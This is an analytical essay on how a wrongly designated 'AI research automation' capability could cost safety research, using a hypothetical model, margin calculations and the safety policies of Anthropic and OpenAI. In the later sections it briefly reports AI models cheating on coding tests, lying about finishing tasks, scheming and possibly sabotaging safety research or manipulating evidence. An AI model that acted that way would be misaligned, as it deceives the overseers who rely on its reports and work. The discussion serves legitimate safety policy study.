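# The cost to safety research of wrongly designating an AI model as able to automate AI research

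## What it means to over-designate a model's research ability

An AI developer over-designates a model when it formally judges that the model has a dangerous capability that the model lacks. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind check their new models for several such capabilities, including hacking into computer systems, giving useful advice on biological weapons, and doing AI research. A positive finding can lead to limits on the model's use, including its use by the company's own researchers. A mistaken finding about research ability is particularly worrying because a model that helps with AI research in general also helps with safety research.

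### Tests, thresholds and designations

The checks go back to safety policies that the companies began to publish in late 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the core of these policies as if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place and, if necessary, delay the model until it does. The written description of X is a threshold. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such policies. The AI research threshold is the level at which a model counts as able to automate AI research and development or to accelerate it dramatically. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version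 3.4* (2026), for instance, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation can meet this threshold.

Developers assess a model's research ability with tasks that resemble their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical set. In one test, the model tries to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In another, it must speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. It also writes low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, improves an existing open-source model within five hours, and enters data-science competitions. Astra solved 78 percent of the debugging tasks, which is below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of the capability, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below its threshold. If OpenAI had concluded that Astra was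 or might be above the threshold, that formal judgment would have been a designation.

The "might be" is there because a model that fails easy research tasks almost certainly cannot do the whole job, but one that passes them may or may not be able to. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs could reveal more ability. Karnofsky considers the hardest test a company could practically run. A model might pass even that and still lack the capability in real use, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so the company should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

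Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note, turns this into a rule for designing tests. A test has to make it "very implausible" that a model could fail it and still triple the pace of progress, but it need not measure how much the model would speed up research. For example, a test might consist of ten research tasks and raise an alarm if the model can complete five of them on its own. A developer that sets the threshold this low will miss few dangerous models but will also stop some harmless ones.

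A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule the capability out. Such a designation is an over-designation only if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI made two precautionary designations for Astra. In biology, the model beat the company's markers on three of four tests, so OpenAI decided to treat it as High, the level that calls for strong safeguards, though it acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the still higher Critical level. Less than four weeks later, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level.

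Fewer and fewer tests can show that a model is unable to automate AI research. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. Its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 was no firmer, as METR (2026) was uncertain but thought full automation unlikely.

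Anthropic had the same problem in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force. It conceded that ruling out the capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. A developer with evidence of this quality can easily err in either direction.

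### One model, two errors

Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Heron. Heron fixes most of the bugs in the debugging test and does well at speeding up a small training run, but it sometimes misreads long instructions. Of twenty employees who try it for a week, seven say it could replace a junior colleague. The developer has to decide whether Heron is over the AI research threshold.

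In one version of the story, Heron cannot automate research. It is quick at any task with a score but poor at choosing which experiments are worth running, so the company's progress speeds up only slightly. If the developer designates Heron, it has over-designated the model, which is a false positive. In the other version, Heron's weak spots disappear once engineers give it better tools and run hundreds of copies in parallel, and it could do most of the research staff's work. If the developer clears Heron, it has missed the capability, which is a false negative. The test scores and the survey are identical in both versions. Reading them more strictly makes a false negative less likely but a false positive more likely, and only better evidence can reduce both risks.

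Whether a designation is an error depends on what Heron can do, not on how well the developer reasoned, so a careful company may over-designate for excellent reasons. It may also have trouble discovering the error, because if nobody uses the model for research, nobody can see it fall short. Forethought suggests that a developer that doubts its designation could pause development, give a few employees access to the model, and measure in a randomised trial how much more they get done.

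A missed capability should eventually show up as faster progress, but even that can remain in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

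### The case for precaution

The argument for tolerating false alarms starts with what happens if the developer misses Heron's ability. Heron speeds up work on its successor, which is better at research and speeds up work on the next model even more. Karnofsky estimates that a leading company has at most a few hundred people in its top frontier research teams, and that a model able to stand in for them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. Forethought considers a more modest case. Suppose better methods normally halve the computing power needed to train a given model every twelve months. If AI triples the pace, the halving takes four months, and after a year the model needs an eighth of the original computing power instead of the half the developer expected. A developer that notices after four months is about 1.6 times further along than it had planned for. The factor is four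 after a year and sixteen after two years. These figures assume the pace stays at triple, although each better model would increase it further.

So the harm grows the longer it takes to notice, while the safeguards take a long time to prepare. These are security that can keep a hostile state from stealing the model, and reliable ways to detect a model that works against its developer. The loop may be weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and Forethought accepts that very rapid progress without extra computing power may never happen. However, there is some evidence that an early form of the loop has begun. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above). According to that summary,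 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

### What a false alarm might cost

Wrongly designating a model can harm people outside the company if the resulting safeguards delay the beneficial uses of AI. Karnofsky thinks such delays could be significant, and he counts them as part of the damage safeguards do, which he holds should be less than the damage they prevent. The usual view is that over-designation does little harm, and only to the developer. If a developer wrongly designates Heron, it spends more on testing and security, releases its product late and loses some ground to a competitor, but these losses stop growing once it discovers the mistake and lifts the limits.

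Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and automated systems, whether or not the public also has access. Safety research is one such use, and much of it happens at the same companies as the research that worries people. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term more narrowly, for models available only inside the company. They expect the most advanced models to exist first in this form, with AI research among their most valuable applications. The danger of a model that can advise on weapons comes largely from outsiders, and a developer can address much of it by controlling what customers get. With a model that can automate AI research, the developer's own use is a large part of the danger, so limits on internal deployment are a natural response. Those limits can restrict safety teams too.

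Those teams do several kinds of work that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on its own with software tools, can take on. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to catch them when they don't. OpenAI's debugging test includes six alignment tasks, in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real past experiments without any hint of what to look for. Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. An agent might collect the text passages that most strongly activate one internal component, propose a description of what the component responds to, and test the description on new passages. Security research protects software, including the models themselves, from attack. After Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and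 patches for them. Automated safety research is work in any of these fields that is done mostly by AI models.

The objection to the usual view is that a false alarm over Heron may slow all of this down. If the work would have made later models safer, the public loses as well as the company, and the harm may outlast the restriction. Anthropic raises a related fear in its 2026 policy, where it argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. That harm comes from falling behind competitors, whereas Heron's developer may still be ahead, but its safety staff have lost a tool. A blanket ban is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's advice that, once AI greatly accelerates research, a developer should, for example, use more than twice as much computing power to run models for alignment as for improving capabilities.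 Forethought is less sure of this proposal than of its others, partly because alignment work may be hard to separate cleanly from the rest.

An over-designated model is by definition weaker than its developer feared. Heron cannot replace the alignment team, so restricting it does not deprive the developer of a fully automated one. But a model well below the threshold can still be useful. Astra solved 78 percent of those debugging tasks while it was below OpenAI's threshold for research ability. The strength of the objection depends heavily on how much such a model speeds up safety work, which has to be measured.

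### Designation, restriction and effect

Arguments about the downsides of caution often conflate the designation, the restriction and the effect. The designation is the judgment that Heron has or may have the capability. The restriction is whatever the developer then forbids or makes conditional. The developer might require closer monitoring, allow only some staff to use Heron, or impose a hold, a period in which nobody may use Heron for some or all research. The effect is the resulting change in the amount and kind of research done.

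OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows the difference between a designation, the restrictions that follow it and their effect, though the case concerned hacking rather than research ability. The designation was OpenAI's finding that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI then paused internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, until their owners made them comply. It also added an initial period of restricted use before making Astra broadly available inside the company as a coding agent. These restrictions were narrower than a ban on the model. Their effect depended on which projects were paused and for how long, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figures for either.

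A designation can also have almost no effect on safety researchers. OpenAI's safeguards for High capability in biology work largely through refusals, blocks and bans in its products for general users, so an alignment team would hardly notice if that designation were wrong. And a developer can take on duties without designating a model. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it no longer wanted to rely on that judgment alone.

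Even during a complete hold on Heron, the alignment team continues its safety research with the previous model or by hand. It loses the speed that Heron would have added.

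## The argument in theory: what a restriction gains and costs

A hold on Heron slows both the alignment team and the people building Heron's successor. The safety work has to be ready before a more dangerous model arrives, so the hold's effect on safety depends on which group it delays more. If it delays the people building the successor more, the alignment team has more time to spare than it had before.

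### The safety margin

A short calculation shows when that happens. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose the alignment team has R months of work left at the speed it manages without Heron. With Heron it works s times as fast and needs R/s months. If the developer imposes a hold of D months, the team gets through D months' worth of the work without Heron and then does the remaining R − D at the faster speed. That takes D + (R − D)/s months in total, so the hold delays the safety work by

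D(1 − 1/s).

The hold must be no longer than R, because otherwise the team finishes before the hold ends. If Heron makes capability research c times as fast, the same reasoning gives a delay of D(1 − 1/c) to the next dangerous capability. The safety margin is the time between the completion of the needed safety work and the arrival of the capability that makes it necessary. A later capability widens the margin and later safety work narrows it, so the hold changes it by

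D(1 − 1/c) − D(1 − 1/s) = D(1/s − 1/c).

If the hold lasts three months, and Heron speeds up safety work by a factor of 1.5 and capability work by a factor of 2, safety work slips by one month and the capability by a month and a half, so the margin grows by half a month. If the developer adds a safety exemption, safety work does not slip and the margin grows by the full month and a half. But if rivals are about to reach the same capability, the hold delays only the safety work, and the margin shrinks by a month. The table repeats these results and shows what happens if Heron instead speeds up safety work more than capability work.

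| What a three-month hold covers | Change in margin if s = 1.5, c = 2 | Change in margin if s = 2, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All research | +0.5 months | −0.5 months |
| All research except safety | +1.5 months | +1.0 month |
| All research, while rivals set the pace | −1.0 month | −1.5 months |

A blanket hold therefore helps only if Heron is more useful for capability research than for safety research. Two papers give some reason to expect that it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a dangerous model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use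 stand-ins such as honesty tests and must judge how much the results show. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Neither paper estimates how much AI would speed up each kind of research. Those estimates would have to come from surveys and company data.

A wrongly designated model is less useful for capability research than its developer feared, but it may be just as useful for safety research as the developer hoped. In that case, the right-hand column could be the better description.

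The value of half a month depends on what the safety team does with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, safety research builds knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous, but nobody has measured how quickly. Gan infers a rate from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed and at about 40 percent under a regime that Gan treats as a twelve-month pause. On those assumptions, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half a month would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73.5 percent, and a month and a half would lower it to about 70 percent. Many people would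 start from a much lower figure than 75 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### When a designation is worth the risk

The developer has to decide before it knows which Heron it has. Let p be the probability that Heron really can automate research, G the margin the developer gains by designating Heron if it can, and L the margin it loses by designating Heron if it cannot. Designating is worthwhile when

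pG > (1 − p)L,

or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L).

Suppose that a capable Heron has the speed-ups used above, 1.5 for safety and 2 for capabilities, so that a three-month blanket hold gains half a month. If a less capable Heron speeds up safety work by 1.25 and capability work by 1.2, the hold delays safety by 0.6 months and capabilities by 0.5, for a loss of 0.1. The developer should then designate Heron if it thinks the chance that Heron is capable is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. This threshold is low because even a mistaken hold slows capability research. If the less capable Heron still sped up safety work by 1.25 but did nothing for capability research, the loss would be 0.6 months and the threshold would rise to about 55 percent.

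Lengthening the hold raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it does not change these percentages. They do depend on how long a developer would take to notice a capability it had missed, because the damage compounds. If the gain from designating Heron doubles for every three extra months that the error would have gone unnoticed, the bar falls from 17 percent to 9 after three extra months and to 5 after six. In the harsher case, it falls from 55 percent to 38 and then 23. The loss from a false alarm can also grow if the developer does not discover its mistake and keeps extending the hold, but only in proportion to the time.

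The rule also gives extreme answers in two cases. With a perfect safety exemption, a false alarm costs no safety margin, so the developer should designate Heron on the slightest suspicion. With a blanket hold and rivals who set the pace, even a correct designation shrinks the margin, so no probability is high enough to justify one. Both answers are based only on months of margin and leave out everything else that the developer or the public might lose.

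### Whether a weaker model would be missed

Safety researchers lose less by going without a weaker model, so defenders of precaution can argue that over-designation limits its own harm. But the loss falls more slowly than the speed-up does. A three-month hold sets the alignment team back two months if the model would have tripled its speed, a month and a half (three quarters as much) if it would have doubled it, and one month if it would have made the team 1.5 times as fast.

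A model can also save a lot of time without being close to the threshold. Forethought estimates that tripling the pace of progress would probably take an AI able to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks. If Heron could do only half of the alignment team's tasks, but did them in almost no time, the team would still finish twice as fast. Forethought's proposed test lets through a model that raises the pace by 50 percent. One way for a model to meet Anthropic's threshold is to replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model that could replace only the alignment team would not meet that condition.

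Models have been doing parts of this work for some time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, mentions several examples in *AI for AI safety* (2025): grading other models' answers during training, labelling the internal components of a network, and searching transcripts for signs that a model is faking good behaviour. None of these tasks requires a model that can run a research programme. Heron's poor judgment about which experiments to run would matter little to a team that chose the experiments itself.

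The better version of the weaker-model argument compares Heron with what the team would use instead. If that is Heron's predecessor, the relevant speed-up is Heron's advantage over that model, not over working by hand. If the predecessor makes the team 1.4 times as fast as unaided researchers and Heron makes it 1.5 times as fast, then s is only about 1.07, and the team loses about six days in a three-month hold. The team therefore loses little if an over-designated model is a small step beyond the last one, but a lot if the model is a large step forward for safety work and still falls short of the threshold.

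### If rivals carry on

In the introduction to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic argues against pausing while rivals continue. It fears that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The current policy no longer includes the earlier promise to bring the company's own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic also argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

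The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the developer is. In the first example, the hold delays the developer's own arrival at the dangerous capability by a month and a half. If the nearest rival is further behind than that, no one else gets there first, and the margin grows by the full half-month. If the rival is exactly one month behind, the hold delays both the capability and the safety work by one month, and the margin stays the same. The blanket hold does harm only if the lead is less than a month. A hold with a safety exemption never does harm, although it achieves nothing if the developer has no lead.

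In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith calls using such a lead "burning" it, as opposed to dropping out of the race. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project thinks the country in front is between four and eight months ahead of the next one, which is ample for a three-month hold. Competing companies within one country may be much closer together. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes using a lead from dropping out of the race. If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model above the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delay development until it either makes a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. Forethought wants companies to set themselves a speed limit, but would let a company exceed it to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

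Anthropic's further claim, that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research, is more doubtful. Carlsmith points out that a company could drop out of the race and still do safety research for everyone's benefit. It would probably have more resources for that work, though its models would fall behind the frontier. A hold of a few months is a much smaller step. Racing also harms safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work before a new one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. However, this is mainly an argument for everyone to slow down, because one company's hold does not stop its rivals from replacing their models as fast as before.

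Rivals might not carry on regardless. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy and gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60 percent if the other country does so, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush as well. But if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, and winning may not be worth that. So both could go slowly without an enforced agreement, as long as each expects the other to. Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one side does not believe in the danger. But companies do sometimes stop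 without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach in 2026 forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios.

### When Heron is the subject of the research

Some safety work studies Heron itself instead of using it as an assistant. Researchers have to run Heron to find out whether it deceives its users, or what happens inside it when it does. They can't do this work with an older model, so Heron's speed-up is in effect infinite and a hold delays the work for as long as the hold lasts. In the three-month example, safety slips by three months and capabilities by one and a half, so the margin shrinks by a month and a half. That is worse than the result with rivals, but it applies only if the rest of the safety work has to wait for these studies.

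Access to stronger models seems to matter for this kind of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that some questions about deceptive models were purely theoretical until more capable models let researchers test them. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can currently test their alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Misbehaviour in such models is often easy to catch because they state their intentions or deceive clumsily, and methods that work on them may fail on stronger ones.

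The best time to pause depends partly on how much models can help with safety research. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which models are capable enough to improve safety radically but could not yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. If the world can delay AI development for only a limited time, Carlsmith thinks a pause may do more good in the sweet spot than earlier, when researchers would spend the extra time with worse models. A false alarm over Heron might use up some of that limited time too soon. But Carlsmith allows that an early pause could make later ones easier, because companies and governments would have had practice.

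The developer can avoid much of this loss by barring Heron from work on its successors while still letting a small team test it in isolation, which is among the simplest kinds of safety exemption. The developer would also benefit from allowing these tests, since a hold on all testing would stop the experiments most likely to show that the designation was wrong.

### Whether to trust the work

The argument so far assumes that the safety work done with Heron is sound. If Heron really can automate research, it may also be able to corrupt that research. Forethought worries that a misaligned AI could subtly sabotage AI development so that later AIs are misaligned too, and it thinks this danger begins well before AI greatly accelerates progress. Anthropic says that once models cross its threshold, they may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It recommends that developers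 then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

If that is right, a hold on a dangerous Heron sets safety research back less than it seems to, because some of the lost work was not worth having. In the extreme case, all of it was worthless, so the capable Heron adds nothing to real safety work and s is 1. The gain from a correct designation then rises from half a month to a month and a half. If the loss from a false alarm stays at 0.1 months, the bar for designating Heron falls from 17 percent to 6 percent.

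Carlsmith argues for using such models anyway. *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, better models speed up capability research, which produces better models. In the other, safe use of today's models improves the methods for making the next ones safe, evaluating risk and restraining development. If capability researchers have vast amounts of fast AI labour and safety researchers have only scarce, slow human labour, Carlsmith expects the first loop to outpace the second unless the world slows it down a great deal. Giving up on AI labour now would mean abandoning the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous.

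The practical goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier, and that it would then help with the remaining work. Carlsmith sets three conditions for success: people must be able to evaluate the research; they must either prevent models from scheming (secretly working against them) or get good work out of schemers anyway; and they must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work, which people can check against results, than about conceptual work, which they can often evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith would look for a different plan before using a suspected schemer, and thinks any such use should be temporary.

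Critics doubt that this can work. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment*, a forum post, compares it to handing the most crucial science humanity will ever do to highly unreliable systems and hoping for the best. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call it an "ordering error" because people would have to solve alignment before they could safely rely on AI to help with it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, go further. As Carlsmith describes their view, humans should find ways to enhance their own intelligence before they attempt to solve alignment.

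Bowkis and colleagues raise an objection that applies even if the model is not hostile. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For instance, a model setting up a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the AI being tested. Ten reassuring papers written by copies of one model may all rest on the same wrong assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence than ten independent papers. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but alignment researchers could discover an error only when a developer releases a dangerous model.

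Checking Heron's work takes time, which reduces the speed-up. If Heron does a month's work in half a month but the team needs another quarter of a month to check it, the real speed-up is 1.33, not 2. If the team checks too little, it may wrongly believe it has finished and count on a margin it does not have.

The two objections apply differently to a wrongly designated model. Sabotage that nobody notices takes considerable skill, and such a model has less skill than its developer feared, so the risk of sabotage is a stronger reason to restrict Heron if it is capable than if it is weak. Weak models do make ordinary errors, however. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29 percent of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch, so they reduce the value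 of a weak model's help without removing it.

### What months of margin leave out

The formula assumes that Heron's speed-ups stay the same until the work is done. But Heron's successor will probably be better at safety research, and a hold on capability research delays the successor too. Suppose the successor would triple the speed of safety work, and a three-month hold with a safety exemption delays it by 1.5 months. During that delay the alignment team works at 1.5 times its unaided speed instead of three times, so it falls behind by the equivalent of 2.25 months of unaided work, which takes 0.75 months to make up at the tripled speed. The exempted hold therefore adds 0.75 months of margin instead of 1.5. By the same calculation, a blanket hold adds 0.25 months instead of 0.5.

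Capability research may speed up much more sharply. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, and the second half of that progress comes in the last three months. Better models make capability research up to ten times as fast for the same computing power. The scenario assumes that they do not speed up safety research at all, so it cannot show what an alignment team loses when it has to work without the newest model.

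Computing power limits both kinds of research. Thousands of copies of Heron could propose experiments far faster than the developer's chips could run them. Gan and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both assume that quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace. A hold also frees chips, and what the developer does with them can matter more than the hold itself. In Gan's scenario, half of the computing power normally goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If the developer moves the capability share to safety during a pause, safety knowledge grows a little more than twice as fast as usual. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, safety knowledge grows half as fast as usual. These settings are illustrative, not estimates. The forum post *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* considers a company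 that devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment both today and when it has human-level AI. At such a company, a safety exemption might protect little work.

Safety and capability research are also hard to separate. In a comment on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, John Wentworth questions treating progress in safety and in capabilities as separate quantities, and doubts that most interventions affect only one. If better alignment methods also make models more useful, a safety exemption will speed up some of the research that the hold was meant to slow.

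Some months of margin are also worth more than others. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so an extra month of safety research completed before then does far more good than one that comes too late. Gan also separates the danger of running a model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the danger of building a stronger model. A hold on internal deployment also reduces the danger of running the current one, because a model that nobody uses has fewer chances to do damage, but the formula doesn't include this benefit.

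The uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is larger than any of these effects. To stay under the risk limit in Gan's scenario, the developer needs enough safety knowledge to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous. Gaining that knowledge would take at least 17.2 months if all of its computing power went to safety research, and the developer has at most 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could succeed. Losing one of the 30 months to a false alarm would raise that minimum only to 59%.

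Some harms can't be measured in months. A delay postpones whatever good safe AI would do, including any protection it might give against other disasters. Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith also warns that badly judged restraint can provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If a developer makes its researchers stop because of Heron, and Heron is harmless, they may be less willing to stop for the next model.

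## What company safety policies require once a model is designated

The holds in these examples are hypothetical. Whether Heron's developer would impose one depends largely on its written safety policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies mostly require tighter security, closer monitoring, and a written argument that the risks are under control. Both also provide for delays in some circumstances, but neither makes a ban on research use the standard response to a model that crosses its AI research threshold.

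### Anthropic's old and new thresholds

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had two AI research thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it produced two years of progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly 1,000-fold growth.

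At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a standard called ASL-3. That standard should stop criminals, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not a state that targets the company specifically. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. At the higher threshold, it needed at least enough security to protect against states, and probably another affirmative case.

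ASL-3 also included a separate deployment standard, which covered what users could do with a model, and Anthropic counted its own employees as users. But AI R&D-4 did not trigger that standard, so as long as the security was good enough, an alignment team could have kept using a designated model as before.

If the security was not good enough, Anthropic could take interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. As a last resort it would delete the weights, though it expected to need this very rarely. These rules matter less now that Anthropic has introduced ASL-3 protections and promises to maintain them.

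Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has a single threshold that a model can meet in either of two ways. One is to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

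In the policy's example of a doubled rate, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year grows 81-fold instead, as much as it would in two normal years.

The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose progress used to run at ninefold a year and a shortage of chips would now cut it to threefold, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. The company is making twice the progress it would without AI, since two years at threefold also give ninefold. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so this does not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

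The first of the two tests is much harder to meet than AI R&D-4 was. Seven of the twenty employees who tried Heron thought it could replace a junior colleague, which would have been a serious warning under the 2025 policy. To meet the test in version 3.4, Heron would have to be able to replace the senior researchers as well. A model that is useful to safety researchers but not dangerous is therefore less likely to meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder consequences, which would bring back some of the risk of designating such a model.

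### What follows from crossing the new threshold

Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should make similar arguments about its own employees, including the chief executive, and about the model's own goals. Anthropic expects these arguments to require an internal usage policy, barriers between parts of the company, and monitoring or restriction of AI systems working inside the company. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

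Under its plan for this threshold, Anthropic will fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble. It will examine its models for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal computation. It also plans to publish its findings in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The plan contains no ban on research, and several of these duties are safety research on the designated model.

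The main exceptions depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. As described in the previous section, Anthropic commits to delay development if it is clearly ahead. It also commits to delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That delay would last until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both commitments cover deployment as well as development, and the policy refers to models "internally deployed", so a delay could in principle take Heron away from the alignment team.

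Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic goes ahead on the argument that the risk from the whole industry is high but its own models add little to it, it must describe the benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must both approve the report.

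The policy thus treats lost safety research as a possible reason to continue with a risky model, but it does not specify how to measure the loss or how much weight to give it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if the model either is an agent that outperforms human research scientists or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for instance) and keeps up that pace for several months.

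OpenAI's framework requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement. For a model rated High in hacking ability, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before it deploys the model on a large scale inside the company. A separate entry in the framework, on models that can act alone for long periods, also requires a written report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical in any category.

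A mistaken High designation for research ability might therefore change almost nothing. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below its threshold for research ability but treated it as High in biology, and the two High designations require the same security controls and report. If OpenAI had wrongly designated Astra as High in research ability too, OpenAI's framework would have required nothing new.

OpenAI's reason for having a High level also suggests that it expects safety researchers to keep working. It wants to have made significant progress on large-scale safety research by the time a model reaches High, so that the results are in place before one reaches Critical. Taking a High model away from safety researchers would work against that aim.

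If a model is designated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Training Heron's successor clearly counts as further development, while using Heron to search old transcripts for signs of deception probably doesn't. Retraining a copy of Heron to test an alignment method might or might not count.

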